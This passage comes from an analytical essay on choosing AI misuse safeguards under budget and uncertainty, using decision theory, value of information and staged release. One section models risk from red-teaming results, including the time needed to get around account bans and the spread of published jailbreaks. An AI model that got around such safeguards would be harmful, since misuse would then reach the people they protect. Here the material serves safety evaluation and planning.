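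At the 5% limit, the method could certify a threshold in only 10 of the 47 combinations, and none of those thresholds exceeded the limit on fresh test data. Across six limits from 5% to 50%, certified thresholds exceeded their limit in 7.8% of settings, compared with 51.7% for thresholds picked from the sample without certification. Uncertified thresholds exceeded the 5% limit in 82.6% of settings.

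Most of these uncertified failures were small. The average excess was 1.17 percentage points, counting settings within the limit as zero. The method picks a threshold whose error in the sample is just inside the limit, so chance will often put the true error just outside. Taking scores at face value exceeded the limit less often, in 42% of settings, but one of its thresholds went over by 73 points. A developer may be able to tolerate a small excess, but not one that large.

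Certification needs a minimum amount of data even when nothing goes wrong. With a limit α and a permitted error probability δ, the number of examples let through without a harmful one among them must be at least

ln δ / ln(1 − α).

This is the exact version of the rule of three, for any confidence level. With δ at 10%, a 5% limit needs 45 clean examples and a 0.1% limit needs 2,302. Better models also help. After Messoudi and Mansar trained a small model on data from these and similar tasks, the number of settings they could certify rose from 13 of 36 to 31.

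Between 44% and 67% of the test items were ones the classifier was meant to catch, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. If only 1% of a service's messages were harmful, a classifier that let everything through would easily meet a 5% limit. A developer should therefore base the limit on its own traffic, or certify the miss rate instead. The guarantee also assumes that future inputs resemble the sample, so Messoudi and Mansar don't claim that it holds against attackers who change their methods.

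### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Red teaming produces results such as "one vulnerability in 1,700 hours", but a developer choosing between safeguards needs to know how much harm each one prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate this from red-teaming results for a hypothetical AI assistant.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need. Red teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many requests each person has gotten answered after each hour of effort. Some safeguards are easier to test separately. For instance, if the service would have banned a red teamer's account, the developer lets the person continue but adds the time that another team needed to get around a ban. The results give a curve of the time it takes to get a given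 number of requests answered.

The developer then estimates how many people attempt the harm each year (a), the damage from each success (D), how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and how the chance of success grows with time. If p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how attackers' willingness to spend time is distributed, the annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

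Safeguards change p(t) by making attacks take longer. Suppose an attacker needs r answers, which would take r/Q days at Q requests a day without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards takes another E(r) days, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers will give up before then.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose ten people a year attempt some harm, each success causes $50m of damage, and anyone who persists long enough has a 10% chance of success. Without an AI assistant, an attempt takes 100 days, and 2% of attackers persist that long. With an unguarded assistant, it takes 20 days, and 30% persist that long. Safeguards add 40 days to the assisted attempt, and 5% of attackers persist for the full 60 days.

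| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 | 2% | $1m |
| Unguarded assistant | 20 | 30% | $15m |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 5% | $2.5m |

The unguarded assistant adds $14m of risk a year and the guarded one adds $1.5m, so the safeguards remove about 89% of the added risk. A developer could use a figure like this as the effectiveness in the residual-loss formula.

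The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Finding one vulnerability in 1,700 hours of testing gives a 95% interval for the rate from one per 300 hours to one per 67,000 hours, even if every hour counts as an independent trial. Estimates of how long attackers will persist may be even less reliable because they come from surveys of experts.

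The model also treats attempts as independent, but once a jailbreak is published, every later attacker can use it without having to find one. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose continuing red teaming after release. In their simulated example of a sudden, complete safeguard failure, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, so a developer that could respond within one month had enough time. They acknowledge that this argument is difficult to make for harms that need only a few requests, because these leave little time to react.

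### Why the best test result is probably too good

Developers usually test several safeguards and buy the one with the best result. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains why that safeguard tends to perform worse than its test result, even when every test is unbiased. Each result is partly luck, and picking the highest favours safeguards that were lucky. Suppose ten safeguards each stop 40% of harmful cases, and each test has a standard error of 20 percentage points. The highest of the ten results will average about 71%, but the safeguard the developer buys will still stop only 40% of harmful cases.

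The remedy is to combine each result with a prior estimate based on how similar safeguards have performed in use. If both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is an average weighted by precision, which is one divided by the square of the uncertainty. Suppose a safeguard has a measured effectiveness of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2, and similar safeguards have averaged 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.15. The measurement has a precision of 1/0.2² = 25 and the prior has 1/0.15² ≈ 44.4, so the measurement gets 36% of the weight:

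0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.544.

The developer should expect the safeguard to stop about 54% of harmful cases, not 80%. A larger test would justify trusting the measurement more. With a standard error of 2 percentage points, the estimate would be 79.3%. But the standard error only accounts for chance variation in which cases the testers drew. If all the cases came from a public collection that the safeguard's makers had trained it on, a test of any size could give the same misleading result.

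The prior needs evidence too, but developers rarely publish how their safeguards performed in use. A developer without better evidence could start from studies such as Young's, which compared classifiers' accuracy on public and new prompts. The worked example already allows for a disappointing result by including an even chance that P stops only 20% of harmful cases, so lowering P's 70% figure as well would count the same doubt twice.

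## Choosing between safeguards under a fixed budget

The developer in the worked example can afford V or P but not both. The usual way to choose is to average over how well each safeguard might perform and buy the one that reduces expected loss more.

V has a 95% chance of stopping everything it covers and otherwise stops nothing, so on average it removes

0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of the loss.

P's average effectiveness is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%, so it removes

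0.90 × 0.45 = 40.5% of the loss.

Out of $100m, V leaves a residual loss of $62m and P leaves $59.5m. P also costs $8m less. If the company can use that money elsewhere, P is better by $10.5m a year. If the safety team loses whatever it doesn't spend, the team may care only about the $2.5m difference in residual loss, which a modest error in the estimates could reverse.

### How far the estimates can move

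The least certain estimate is the 50% chance that P's tests represent real use. Call this probability r. P then removes

0.90 × (0.70 × r + 0.20 × (1 − r)) = 18% + 45% × r.

This equals V's 38% when r is 20/45, or about 44%. P removes more of the loss than V only if r is higher than that. A developer who estimated r at 50% from a few test reports could easily have estimated 40%, so the choice is close on residual loss alone.

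Including the price makes the comparison less close. V costs $8m more, so it is worth buying only if it removes at least eight percentage points more of the loss. This requires r to be below 12/45, or about 27%.

Coverage matters as much as r. V would remove slightly more than P if it covered 43% of the loss instead of 40%, or if P covered 84% instead of 90%. The 95% probability that V's assumptions hold doesn't affect the choice, because even if they were certain to hold, V would remove only 40% of the loss, which is less than P removes. A developer with a few days to improve its estimates should therefore spend them on where the loss occurs and on how P's test cases compare with real ones. Whether to pay for new tests is a separate decision.

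### When the probability is only a range

The developer may be able to justify only a range for r, such as 20% to 80%. Over that range, P removes 27% to 54% of the loss, while V removes 38% whatever r is.

A developer in this position should first check whether one safeguard is better throughout the range. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to choose one option over another only if the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set. Utility here can mean the share of loss removed. If the range had been 50% to 80%, P would pass this test and the developer could choose it without further analysis. With a range of 20% to 80%, neither safeguard passes, because V is better below 44% and P is better above it.

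Maximin expected utility is one way to decide such cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), characterise a person who considers a whole set C of probability distributions and ranks each option f by its lowest expected utility,

min over P in C of E<sub>P</sub>[u(f)],

where u is the utility of an outcome. The person then chooses the option for which this minimum is highest. V's minimum is 38% and P's is 27%, so maximin picks V. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from a list of conditions on preferences. One of these is uncertainty aversion, which roughly means that someone who is indifferent between two options with unknown odds never objects to a mixture of them.

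Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, accounts for mistakes in both directions. An option's regret is how much less it achieves than the best option would, given the true value of r. The rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| r | V removes | P removes | Regret from buying V | Regret from buying P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 27% | 0 | 11 points |
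| 80% | 38% | 54% | 16 points | 0 |

Buying P leaves the developer at most 11 points worse off than the better choice would, while buying V can leave it 16 points worse off, so P is the minimax regret choice.

When there are two options and their results change linearly with r, minimax regret always leads to the option that is better at the middle of the range. Here the middle is 50%, so the choice is the same as with the original average. If the range ran from 10% to 70%, its middle would be 40% and the choice would be V. So a developer that uses minimax regret because it can't defend a single probability still relies on the two ends of the range, which may be just as hard to defend.

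### Requiring a minimum result

A company might instead require any safeguard it buys to have at least a 90% probability of removing at least 30% of the loss. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced such requirements, called chance constraints, into the mathematics of planning in 1959. V meets the requirement because it removes 40% of the loss with a probability of 95%. P doesn't, because it removes either 63% or 18% with equal probability.

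The result depends heavily on the two numbers in the requirement. If the company asked for at least 15% with a probability of 99%, P would qualify, because it never removes less than 18%. V would not, because it has a 5% chance of removing nothing. Both requirements sound cautious, so someone who already prefers V or P could choose the one that favors it. To prevent this, the company should set its requirement before it looks at the candidates, and base it on something external, such as how large a loss it could survive.

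Maximin has a similar ambiguity. The statistician Abraham Wald developed an older form of the rule that uses the worst outcome instead of the worst probability. It would pick P, because V's worst outcome is worse than P's. Gilboa and Schmeidler's form picks V in this example because the developer treats the 95% as exactly right while allowing r to vary by 60 points. If V's probability were also a range, this form would still pick V as long as the lower end stayed above 67.5%, the point at which V removes 27%. An error that large in the 95% seems unlikely if engineers have inspected the assumptions.

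### Matching the rule to the loss

Minimising expected loss is usually good enough for recurring losses that the company can absorb. Suppose the system makes many small errors, such as wrongful refunds, and the company makes many decisions about them. Some of its safeguards will do worse than expected and others better, but if its probabilities are about right on average, the company will lose less over time than it would under a more cautious rule. The developer can still use this method when the range for r is wide, by averaging over the range. If it has no reason to favour the upper or lower half, the average will again be near 50%.

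This argument is much weaker for a loss that would end the company or that nobody could reverse. The company wouldn't be around to benefit from better luck later, and nobody could use lessons from the failure to repair the damage. In these cases, it makes sense to set a hard limit on the probability of that particular harm.

Suppose the system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $20bn, which accounts for $20m of the $100m expected loss. Suppose also that both safeguards cover this catastrophe. V would reduce the chance to one in 20,000 on average. P would reduce it to about one in 1,800, or one in 3,300 if its tests represent real use. V would meet a limit of one in 10,000 and P would not, even though P removes more of the total loss. But if V did not cover the catastrophe, it would leave the chance at one in 1,000, and neither safeguard would meet the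 limit. The developer would then have to restrict the system or not release it.

A requirement on the share of total loss removed, such as the 30% requirement, can't distinguish these two cases, because V meets it whether or not it reduces losses from the catastrophe. A company that worries about a specific disaster should set a requirement for losses from that disaster.

Hard limits also ignore how narrowly a safeguard passes or fails. A safeguard that just misses the limit is rejected just like a useless one, and one that does far better than the limit requires gets no extra credit. If several candidates meet the limit, the company still needs another rule, presumably expected loss, to choose among them.

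Maximin gives the best guarantee available to someone with no basis for weighting the values in a range, but it ignores evidence that leaves the worst value unchanged. If new data persuaded the developer that r could be as high as 95%, but didn't rule out 20%, maximin would still pick V. The rule also puts little-studied safeguards at a disadvantage, because the lower end of a wide range often reflects missing evidence more than bad performance. If r turned out to be 80%, choosing V would add $16m a year in losses.

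Minimax regret appeals to a manager who will have to justify the decision afterwards, because it limits how wrong the decision can look. But adding an option that nobody buys can change which safeguard the rule selects. Suppose a third safeguard removes 50% of the loss if P's tests are unrepresentative and 25% if they are representative, perhaps because it handles the unusual messages that P handles badly. It removes 45% on average when r is 20%, and 30% when r is 80%. P's largest regret rises from 11 points to 18, because the developer could have bought the new safeguard and done better when r is 20%. V's largest regret stays at 16, and the new safeguard's is 24. The rule now selects V instead of P, though neither has changed. This reversal is hard to defend, and it gives a supplier of V a reason to add candidates to the list.

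For ordinary losses, the expected-loss calculation and its break-even point are probably the best basis for the decision. On that basis P is the better choice, because its residual loss is slightly lower than V's and it has a clear advantage once price is included. V becomes the better choice if the developer has set a limit on a catastrophic harm that V covers, and P can't meet that limit.

### Overpaying for certainty

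Many buyers would still prefer V, because it feels close to a sure thing. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied a similar preference using what they called probabilistic insurance, a policy with some chance of refunding the premium instead of paying a valid claim. They showed that people disliked the policy, even though, at a suitably reduced premium, a risk-averse person who followed expected utility theory would prefer it to an ordinary one.

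In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) studied a more realistic version with no refund. They asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a $125,000 house with a one-in-200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay up to $700 a year for full insurance. If there was a 1% chance that the insurer wouldn't pay after a fire, the median fell to $500.

The extra risk is very small. An uninsured fire would happen on average once in 20,000 years, which makes the average loss $6.25 a year. Using a standard model of risk aversion, Wakker and colleagues calculated that someone willing to pay $700 for full insurance should pay about $693 for the other policy, a reduction of about $7. The students wanted a reduction of $200.

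The median also fell, from $1,300 to $900, when the house was worth $250,000. In two other surveys, the researchers stated the price of full insurance and asked how much people would pay for a version with a 1% chance of default. For car insurance, 144 students would pay $70 instead of $100. For protection on an international investment, 75 money managers would pay $750 instead of $1,000, so professional experience with risk didn't remove the effect.

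One might suppose that the students were simply afraid of losing everything. Wakker and colleagues derived a lower bound on the price that a risk-averse person should accept. If p is the chance of a fire, d the chance of default, y the price of full insurance, and k the number of times more valuable a dollar is after an uninsured fire than before, the price should be at least

(1 − d) × y − d × y × p × (k − 1).

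With the survey's numbers, the bound is 693 − 0.035 × (k − 1) dollars. It falls to $500 only when k is about 5,500, which means that a dollar would be worth thousands of times more to someone who had lost the house. That is believable only if the loss were literally ruinous, and Wakker and colleagues exclude such losses from their result.

Their explanation comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually make risky choices. It says that people give small probabilities too much weight, especially the smallest. In one version of the theory, a one-in-200 chance of fire gets a weight of about 5%, and a one-in-20,000 chance of a fire that the insurer doesn't pay for gets about 1.2%. The second risk is only a hundredth as likely as the first, but its weight is 23% as large. The theory therefore predicts a price 23% below that of full insurance, which is fairly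 close to what people said.

V is also a form of probabilistic insurance. Its 5% chance of failing is five times the default risk in the surveys, but the word "verified" makes that easy to forget. Wakker and colleagues point out that all real insurance carries some risk of default, which sellers rarely mention. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) add that people tend to treat extremely likely events as certain. A buyer might therefore ignore V's 5% chance of failing until someone mentions it, and then worry about it far too much. In the worked example, eliminating that chance would raise the share of the loss V removes from 38% to 40%, which would be worth $2m a year.

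People seem to mind incomplete coverage much less than unreliable coverage. Wakker and colleagues asked 57 business students to price one insurance policy with a 1% chance of not paying and another that always paid 99% of the damage. The median student would pay 50% as much for the first as for full insurance, and 95% as much for the second. V's main weakness is that it covers only 40% of the loss, while P's is that it may not work well. If developers react as the students did, they will tend to mind P's weakness more than V's, even where the expected losses are equal.

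Wakker and colleagues regard the preference as a major departure from rational choice. They seem right about the policy in their survey, since respondents knew that the chance of default was exactly 1%. The insurer would draw a random two-digit number and refuse the claim if the number matched the last two digits of the customer's social security number.

Nobody knows P's odds that precisely, and a buyer may reasonably suspect that the supplier's tests overstate them. The buyer should then lower r once and check whether it falls below 44%.

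Certainty can also save money, because a company that knew no forbidden payment could go out would need no staff to look for such payments. The developer should subtract that saving from V's price. However, V has a 5% chance of doing nothing, so dismissing those staff would probably be a mistake.

### Choosing among many safeguards

A developer usually has several safeguards to choose from. The obvious method is to divide the expected loss each one removes by its cost, rank them by the result, and buy from the top until the budget runs out. In the worked example, each $1m spent on P removes $20.25m of expected loss, compared with $3.8m for V.

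This method gives the best result if the developer can buy part of a safeguard for part of the price and the safeguards' combined effect is the sum of their separate effects. Under these conditions, moving money from a safeguard higher on the list to one lower down can only reduce the amount of loss prevented. The second condition fails when two safeguards stop the same harm, and the developer then has to work out their combined effect.

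The first condition fails for most verified safeguards, because a half-finished proof is worth very little. Suppose P isn't available, the budget is $10m, and the developer can buy V or a $1m filter that removes 5% of the loss. The filter removes $5m of loss per $1m spent, so it ranks above V. But buying it leaves $9m, which isn't enough for V. Following the ranking therefore removes 5% of the loss, whereas buying V alone would remove 38%.

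Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. With a short list, the developer can check every affordable combination. Twenty candidates have about a million combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. A quicker method is to compare the set produced by the ranking with the best single affordable safeguard, and buy whichever removes more risk.

The quicker method always achieves at least half of the best possible result, as long as effects add up and each candidate is affordable by itself. Suppose we buy candidates in order of value for money until one doesn't fit. Together, the candidates already bought and the one that didn't fit cost more than the budget and are the best value on the list, so their combined effect is at least as large as that of any affordable set. Either the candidates already bought or the one that didn't fit must therefore achieve at least half of the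 best possible result. In the example, the method compares 5% with 38% and correctly buys V.

Buying V leaves $1m of the original $11m for other safeguards, while buying P leaves $9m. If the $1m filter stops harms that neither V nor P covers, V and the filter would together remove 43% of the loss for $11m. P and the filter would remove 45.5% for $3m, leaving $8m for other safeguards on the list.

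### Evidence from life-saving programmes

No one seems to have measured how much AI developers lose by choosing safeguards badly, but researchers have tried to do so for health and safety measures. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) compared 57 life-saving programmes and found that cost per life saved varied so widely that the monetary value placed on a life usually didn't affect which policies looked worthwhile. Similarly, as long as P removes more of the loss than V for less money, it is the better choice whether the unprotected loss is $10m or $1bn.

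Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures in the United States. The median was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8m for the control of toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10bn per year of life saved.

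Tammy Tengs and John Graham then estimated the nationwide effect of these differences, using national figures for 185 of the measures. In a 1997 account for the NCPA, a US think tank, Tengs reported that the 185 measures cost about $21.4bn a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures would have saved about 1.23 million years of life, a difference they estimated at about 60,000 lives a year.

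The same account tests four ways of ranking ten measures, keeping spending at its current level of about $210m a year.

| What to fund first | Years of life saved each year |
|---|---|
| Current pattern of spending | 7,645 |
| Measures that save the most years of life | 8,357 |
| Measures with the lowest total cost | 8,367 |
| Measures that affect the most people | 8,999 |
| Measures with the lowest cost per year of life | 9,325 |

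Ranking by cost per year of life came first, and was guaranteed to, because the plans could fund part of a measure. Each of the four plans spent its remaining money on heart transplants for between 26% and 61% of the patients who needed them. A developer can't buy only part of V, so such a ranking isn't guaranteed to come first in its case.

The larger estimate has met serious criticism. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that 90 of the 185 measures were controls on toxic substances, and that the US Environmental Protection Agency had never implemented 79 of them. Tengs and Graham had treated at least 59 of those 79 as partly in use. If nobody was paying for these controls, their calculation reallocated spending that had never occurred.

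Tengs replied that experts had estimated how far companies adopted the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, objected that Tengs hadn't disclosed the experts' reasons or said which controls they meant. She also thought it implausible that companies would adopt such expensive controls voluntarily. Without the underlying data, the figure of 60,000 lives deserves little confidence, but the finding that costs per year of life saved differ enormously doesn't depend on that figure.

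Heinzerling's objection also applies to a developer's budget. Cancelling one safeguard can fund another only if the company is actually spending money on the one it cancels. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Tradeoffs* notes that many trade-offs between public programmes exist only in theory, because no policymaker has the power to make them. A company with a single safety budget, however, can move money from one safeguard to another.

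Heinzerling also objected that Tengs and Graham counted only human lives, which put environmental rules at a disadvantage because they also protect ecosystems. Tengs replied that other measures had uncounted benefits too. A developer's ranking can go wrong in the same way if it includes refund fraud, which has a known dollar loss, but omits a breach of users' privacy because nobody has given it a monetary value. A verified limit on payments would then look better than it should compared with a classifier that also catches leaked addresses. Even a rough estimate of the privacy harm, with a wide range, would distort the ranking less than counting it as zero.

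## Deciding whether to pay for more testing first

On residual loss alone, P is a slightly better choice than V for the developer in the worked example. P is expected to remove more of the loss if the chance that its tests represent real use is above 44%, and the developer puts that chance at 50%. Before choosing, the developer could spend part of its $11m budget on finding out whether the tests do represent real use. V costs $10m, so the developer can spend up to $1m on this evidence and still afford either safeguard.

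### What a test is worth

Call P sound if its existing tests represent real use. Suppose a $1m test would show for certain whether P is sound. If it is, P removes 63% of the loss and the developer buys it. If it isn't, P removes only 18%, so the developer buys V, which removes 38% on average. The two results are equally likely, so the developer can expect to remove

0.5 × 63% + 0.5 × 38% = 50.5% of the loss.

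Without the test it would buy P and expect to remove 40.5%. The test adds ten percentage points, worth $10m a year.

Decision theorists call this gain the expected value of perfect information. It is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, minus the average result of the best choice without knowing it. The idea comes from statistical decision theory. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) treated experiments and the decisions that follow them as a single problem.

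Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose a $1m test passes P 90% of the time if P is sound and 30% of the time if it is unsound. The developer can update its 50% estimate that P is sound after either result.

| Result | Probability | Chance that P is sound | P removes | V removes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 60% | 75% | 51.75% | 38% | P |
| Fail | 40% | 12.5% | 23.6% | 38% | V |

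The developer can now expect to remove 0.6 × 51.75% + 0.4 × 38% = 46.25% of the loss. The gain of 5.75 points, or $5.75m, is the expected value of sample information, meaning the value of this imperfect test. It can never exceed the value of perfect information, so if perfect information would be worth less than a test costs, the developer can reject the test without working out how accurate it is.

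An experiment can be worth much less than perfect information. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, uses both values to decide which AI pilot projects a company should fund. In one invented case, a company stands to gain $1.5m from expanding a project if a control stops enough unsafe actions. Perfect information about the control would be worth about $1.14m, but an experiment with 59 planted unsafe attempts would be worth about $365,000. A company that used the value of perfect information to set its budget for the experiment could pay three times what the experiment was worth.

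The $10m and $5.75m also leave out the cost of the safeguards. A developer that buys V because of the test spends $8m more than it would have spent on P. With the perfect test this happens half the time, which reduces the gain to $6m, or $5m after paying for the test. With the imperfect test it happens 40% of the time, which reduces the gain to $2.55m, or $1.55m after paying for the test. Both tests are still worth buying, but the imperfect one is worth much less than $5.75m.

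If V cost $11m, the developer could still choose either safeguard today, but paying for the test would leave $10m, which isn't enough for V. It would then have to buy P even if P failed the test. The developer would have spent $1m on the test and would still remove 40.5% on average.

### Tests that cannot change the choice

Information has value only if some possible result would lead to a different choice. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit this point to Ronald Howard's 1966 work and prove a related one, that a check never lowers the average loss from an action that someone will take anyway. In the worked example, if the developer buys P whatever the imperfect test finds, P removes 51.75% of the loss after a pass and 23.6% after a failure. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average is 40.5%, the same as before the test.

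Testing after the decision is usually a waste of money. If the developer buys P for $2m and then pays $1m to test it, it has $8m left, which isn't enough to switch to V. A late test is useful only if the developer still has something to decide, such as whether to restrict the system. Before paying for any test, the developer should write down what it will do after each result, and skip the test if it would do the same thing every time.

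A test can reduce uncertainty and still not be worth paying for. An inspection might settle whether V's assumptions hold, but the developer would buy P even if it knew they did. The inspection becomes useful only if the developer first learns that P is unsound. The developer would then buy V if V worked and P if it didn't, removing 38.9% on average instead of 38%. Perfect information about V is worth nothing by itself but adds $450,000 to the value of perfect information about P.

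A test of P also has to tell a sound P from an unsound one. With even odds beforehand, the chance that P is sound after a failure is

f<sub>s</sub> / (f<sub>s</sub> + f<sub>u</sub>),

where f<sub>s</sub> and f<sub>u</sub> are the chances that a sound and an unsound P would fail. This drops below the break-even point of 44% only if f<sub>u</sub> is more than 1.25 times f<sub>s</sub>. The imperfect test easily qualifies, because an unsound P is seven times as likely to fail it. Another run on public prompts probably would not. P has already done well on such prompts, and it would presumably do well again whether or not real users write like that. Public prompts are tempting because someone has already collected and labelled them, while a sample of real messages takes work and may need users' permission.

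Testing each prompt only once or a few times is another easy option. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes benchmarks that take one or three answers per prompt, with the model's randomness turned off. These are cheap and cover many topics, but they can't measure how often a model fails when many people send it the same prompt. If a model with its randomness on gave a harmful answer to some prompt 2% of the time, three trials would all look fine 94% of the time. A thousand users sending that prompt would get about 20 harmful answers. Repeating prompts costs more, but the tester can choose the number of repetitions in advance based on how precise the estimate needs to be.

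Sometimes a company's own rules have already settled the choice. Srivastava compares three versions of an invented refund tool. The first recommends refunds to staff, and an $80,000 pilot deserves funding because it would yield information worth about $151,000. The second issues each refund after a person approves it. The company's risk rules would forbid the planned expansion whatever a pilot found, so Srivastava recommends redesigning the project first, even though a $140,000 pilot would yield information worth about $335,000. The third issues refunds by itself up to a limit. Even perfect information about it would be worth only about $89,000, while a live pilot would cost $200,000.

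All the figures in these examples are invented. Srivastava's software passes 279 tests, which show that it applies the rules as written. Nobody has yet shown that the rules lead real companies to fund better pilots.

### Where to test and when to stop

A developer with many uncertain estimates needs to know which ones matter. In *Which LLM for Which Work?*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) study this problem for a company that must assign a language model to each kind of work under a fixed budget. The company knows the prices but has unreliable scores for how well each model does each job.

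Their method first finds the best affordable assignment on the current scores. It then lowers the chosen models' scores and raises all the others, each as far as the evidence allows, and solves the problem again. If the first assignment is still the best, no plausible set of scores can change the result, and the company can stop testing. Otherwise, the differences between the two assignments show which scores are worth buying next.

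The same check works for choosing between V and P. If the chance that P is sound could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, testing P could change the choice. If the range were 50% to 80%, the developer could choose without more testing.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method mainly by replaying recorded benchmark results. In one set of replays, a company relied on its own usage records, which can make a model look better than it is if it happened to receive easy requests. Buying 35% of the possible new scores removed 32% of the resulting loss in quality. Unlimited data of the same kind would have removed only slightly more.

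More scores of the same kind can't correct a judge that measures the wrong thing. Khosravi and Huo examined a log of video recommendations that recorded both clicks and likes, and used clicks as a stand-in for likes, which the company cared about. They found that their method would let a company stop testing in one of 210 benchmark cases if its scores were as unreliable as those clicks.

Better information might be worth a lot. On 150 paid programming tasks, choosing models by the available scores earned about $1,000 more than using the best single model throughout. Knowing in advance how each model would do on each task would have earned a further $35,000. That is an upper limit, because no affordable test could predict every task, and the company would have needed to choose a model for each task separately.

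Testing only while the next test is worth more than it costs can also mean stopping too early, because two tests may be useful together when neither is useful alone. Wang and colleagues found this in a simulation of an AI agent that decides which facts to check before acting. When the agent considered one check at a time, it took only 17% of the actions that were in fact safe. When it could also plan two checks ahead, it took all of them, but its checking costs rose about twentyfold.

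### Checks before individual actions

The agent in that simulation repeatedly faces a small version of the developer's choice. Suppose it remembers a customer's address from two months ago. It could ship a parcel there, pay to check the address first, or decline to ship. Wang and colleagues prove that the best option depends on what a mistake would cost, even if the agent's confidence in the address stays the same.

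For example, say there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, declining costs $20, and a check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Shipping unchecked costs 10% of the loss from a misdirected parcel, on average. An agent that checks will ship if the check confirms the address and decline otherwise. It pays $1 for the check, declines 18% of the time, and still sends 1% of parcels to a wrong address. If a misdirected parcel costs x dollars, checking therefore costs

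1 + 0.18 × 20 + 0.01x = 4.6 + 0.01x.

The agent should ship without checking if x is below about $51, check if x is between $51 and $1,540, and decline without checking if x is higher, because even a confirmed address would then leave too much risk. More dangerous actions therefore don't always justify more testing. If the only available test is unreliable and a failure would be disastrous, the developer may do better to skip the test and not release the system.

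Wang and colleagues built a program that makes this calculation before each action, and tested it three times on each of 640 simulated cases. Its checks cost 38.3% less than checking everything and 33.9% less than a static policy with the same information. The program approved no harmful actions, while checking everything let them through in 23.7% of cases, presumably because some checks gave wrong answers and some facts had no check available. When the researchers included the agent's planning mistakes, about 7% of the program's runs ended in harm.

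Results in a second environment were more mixed. Checks cost 21.3% less than under the static policy, but the agent completed 28.0% of its tasks instead of 30.5%, and harmful actions got through in 7.9% of cases. Both environments include only the harms their designers modelled.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also buy evidence by releasing the system to a few users first. Suppose it gives the system, guarded by P, to 10% of users for a month. If harm is proportional to use, the expected loss over that month is

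$100m × 0.1 × 1/12 × 0.595 ≈ $0.5m.

This is less than the $1m that the test costs, and it yields data on real users. But the developer would need P's supplier to offer a trial for $1m or less, because it couldn't afford V after buying P outright. It would also need a way to notice the cases that P misses, such as having staff review a sample of conversations, because a month with no reported misses may otherwise only mean that nobody checked.

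The first stage has to last long enough for harmful cases to turn up. Srivastava considers a refund system in which 1% of actions are unsafe. A 95% chance of observing at least 59 unsafe attempts would require 7,211 refunds, or 24 days at 300 a day. Planting unsafe attempts is a quicker way to test how the control handles those cases, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

A good result at a small scale may not carry over to a larger one. In the same example, each unsafe refund that gets through costs $200, and the company will accept a loss of up to $300,000 a year. At 300 refunds a day, the expected loss is $219,000 a year with no control, so the pilot passes. The company then plans to issue 1,644 refunds a day, which would raise the loss to $1.2m a year, so a control would have to stop 75% of unsafe refunds. Its reviewers catch 85% of the unsafe refunds they examine, but they can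 review only 600 refunds a day, so they would stop about 31%. To stay within its limit, the company would need capacity for 1,451 reviews a day or would have to keep refunds below about 921 a day. The shortage of reviewers wouldn't show up in the pilot, because at 300 refunds a day they could examine every one.

Staged release is most dangerous when a single failure could be catastrophic. In the earlier example, a system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20bn catastrophe. During a month with 10% of users, the chance would be about one in 400,000 if P is sound and one in 150,000 if it isn't. In either case the month would almost certainly pass without a catastrophe, which would leave the developer's 50% estimate practically unchanged. The developer would learn much only if the catastrophe happened. A small first stage may also not reduce the danger in proportion to its size,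 since one determined attacker among the early users could be enough to cause the catastrophe.

For harms like this, the developer needs evidence that can be gathered without exposing anyone to them. It can attack the system in an isolated environment, or use a shadow run, in which the system makes decisions on live cases but nothing carries them out. For this reason, Srivastava limits the autonomous refund tool to a $15,000 shadow run. The run would measure how often the tool makes mistakes, but not what happens when people respond to its actions.

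### When to test again

A test result applies to a particular system, use and set of known attacks, so the developer should decide in advance which changes, such as a new version of the guarded model, call for a new test. Refusal rates can shift within weeks, as GPT-5.5's did in the BioTIER results. Suppose the developer has confirmed that P is sound but thinks there is a 20% chance that a model update has since made it unsound. P would then remove 54% of the loss on average, which is still more than V would. If the developer could still switch to V, a perfect retest would raise that average to 58%, a gain worth $4m a year.

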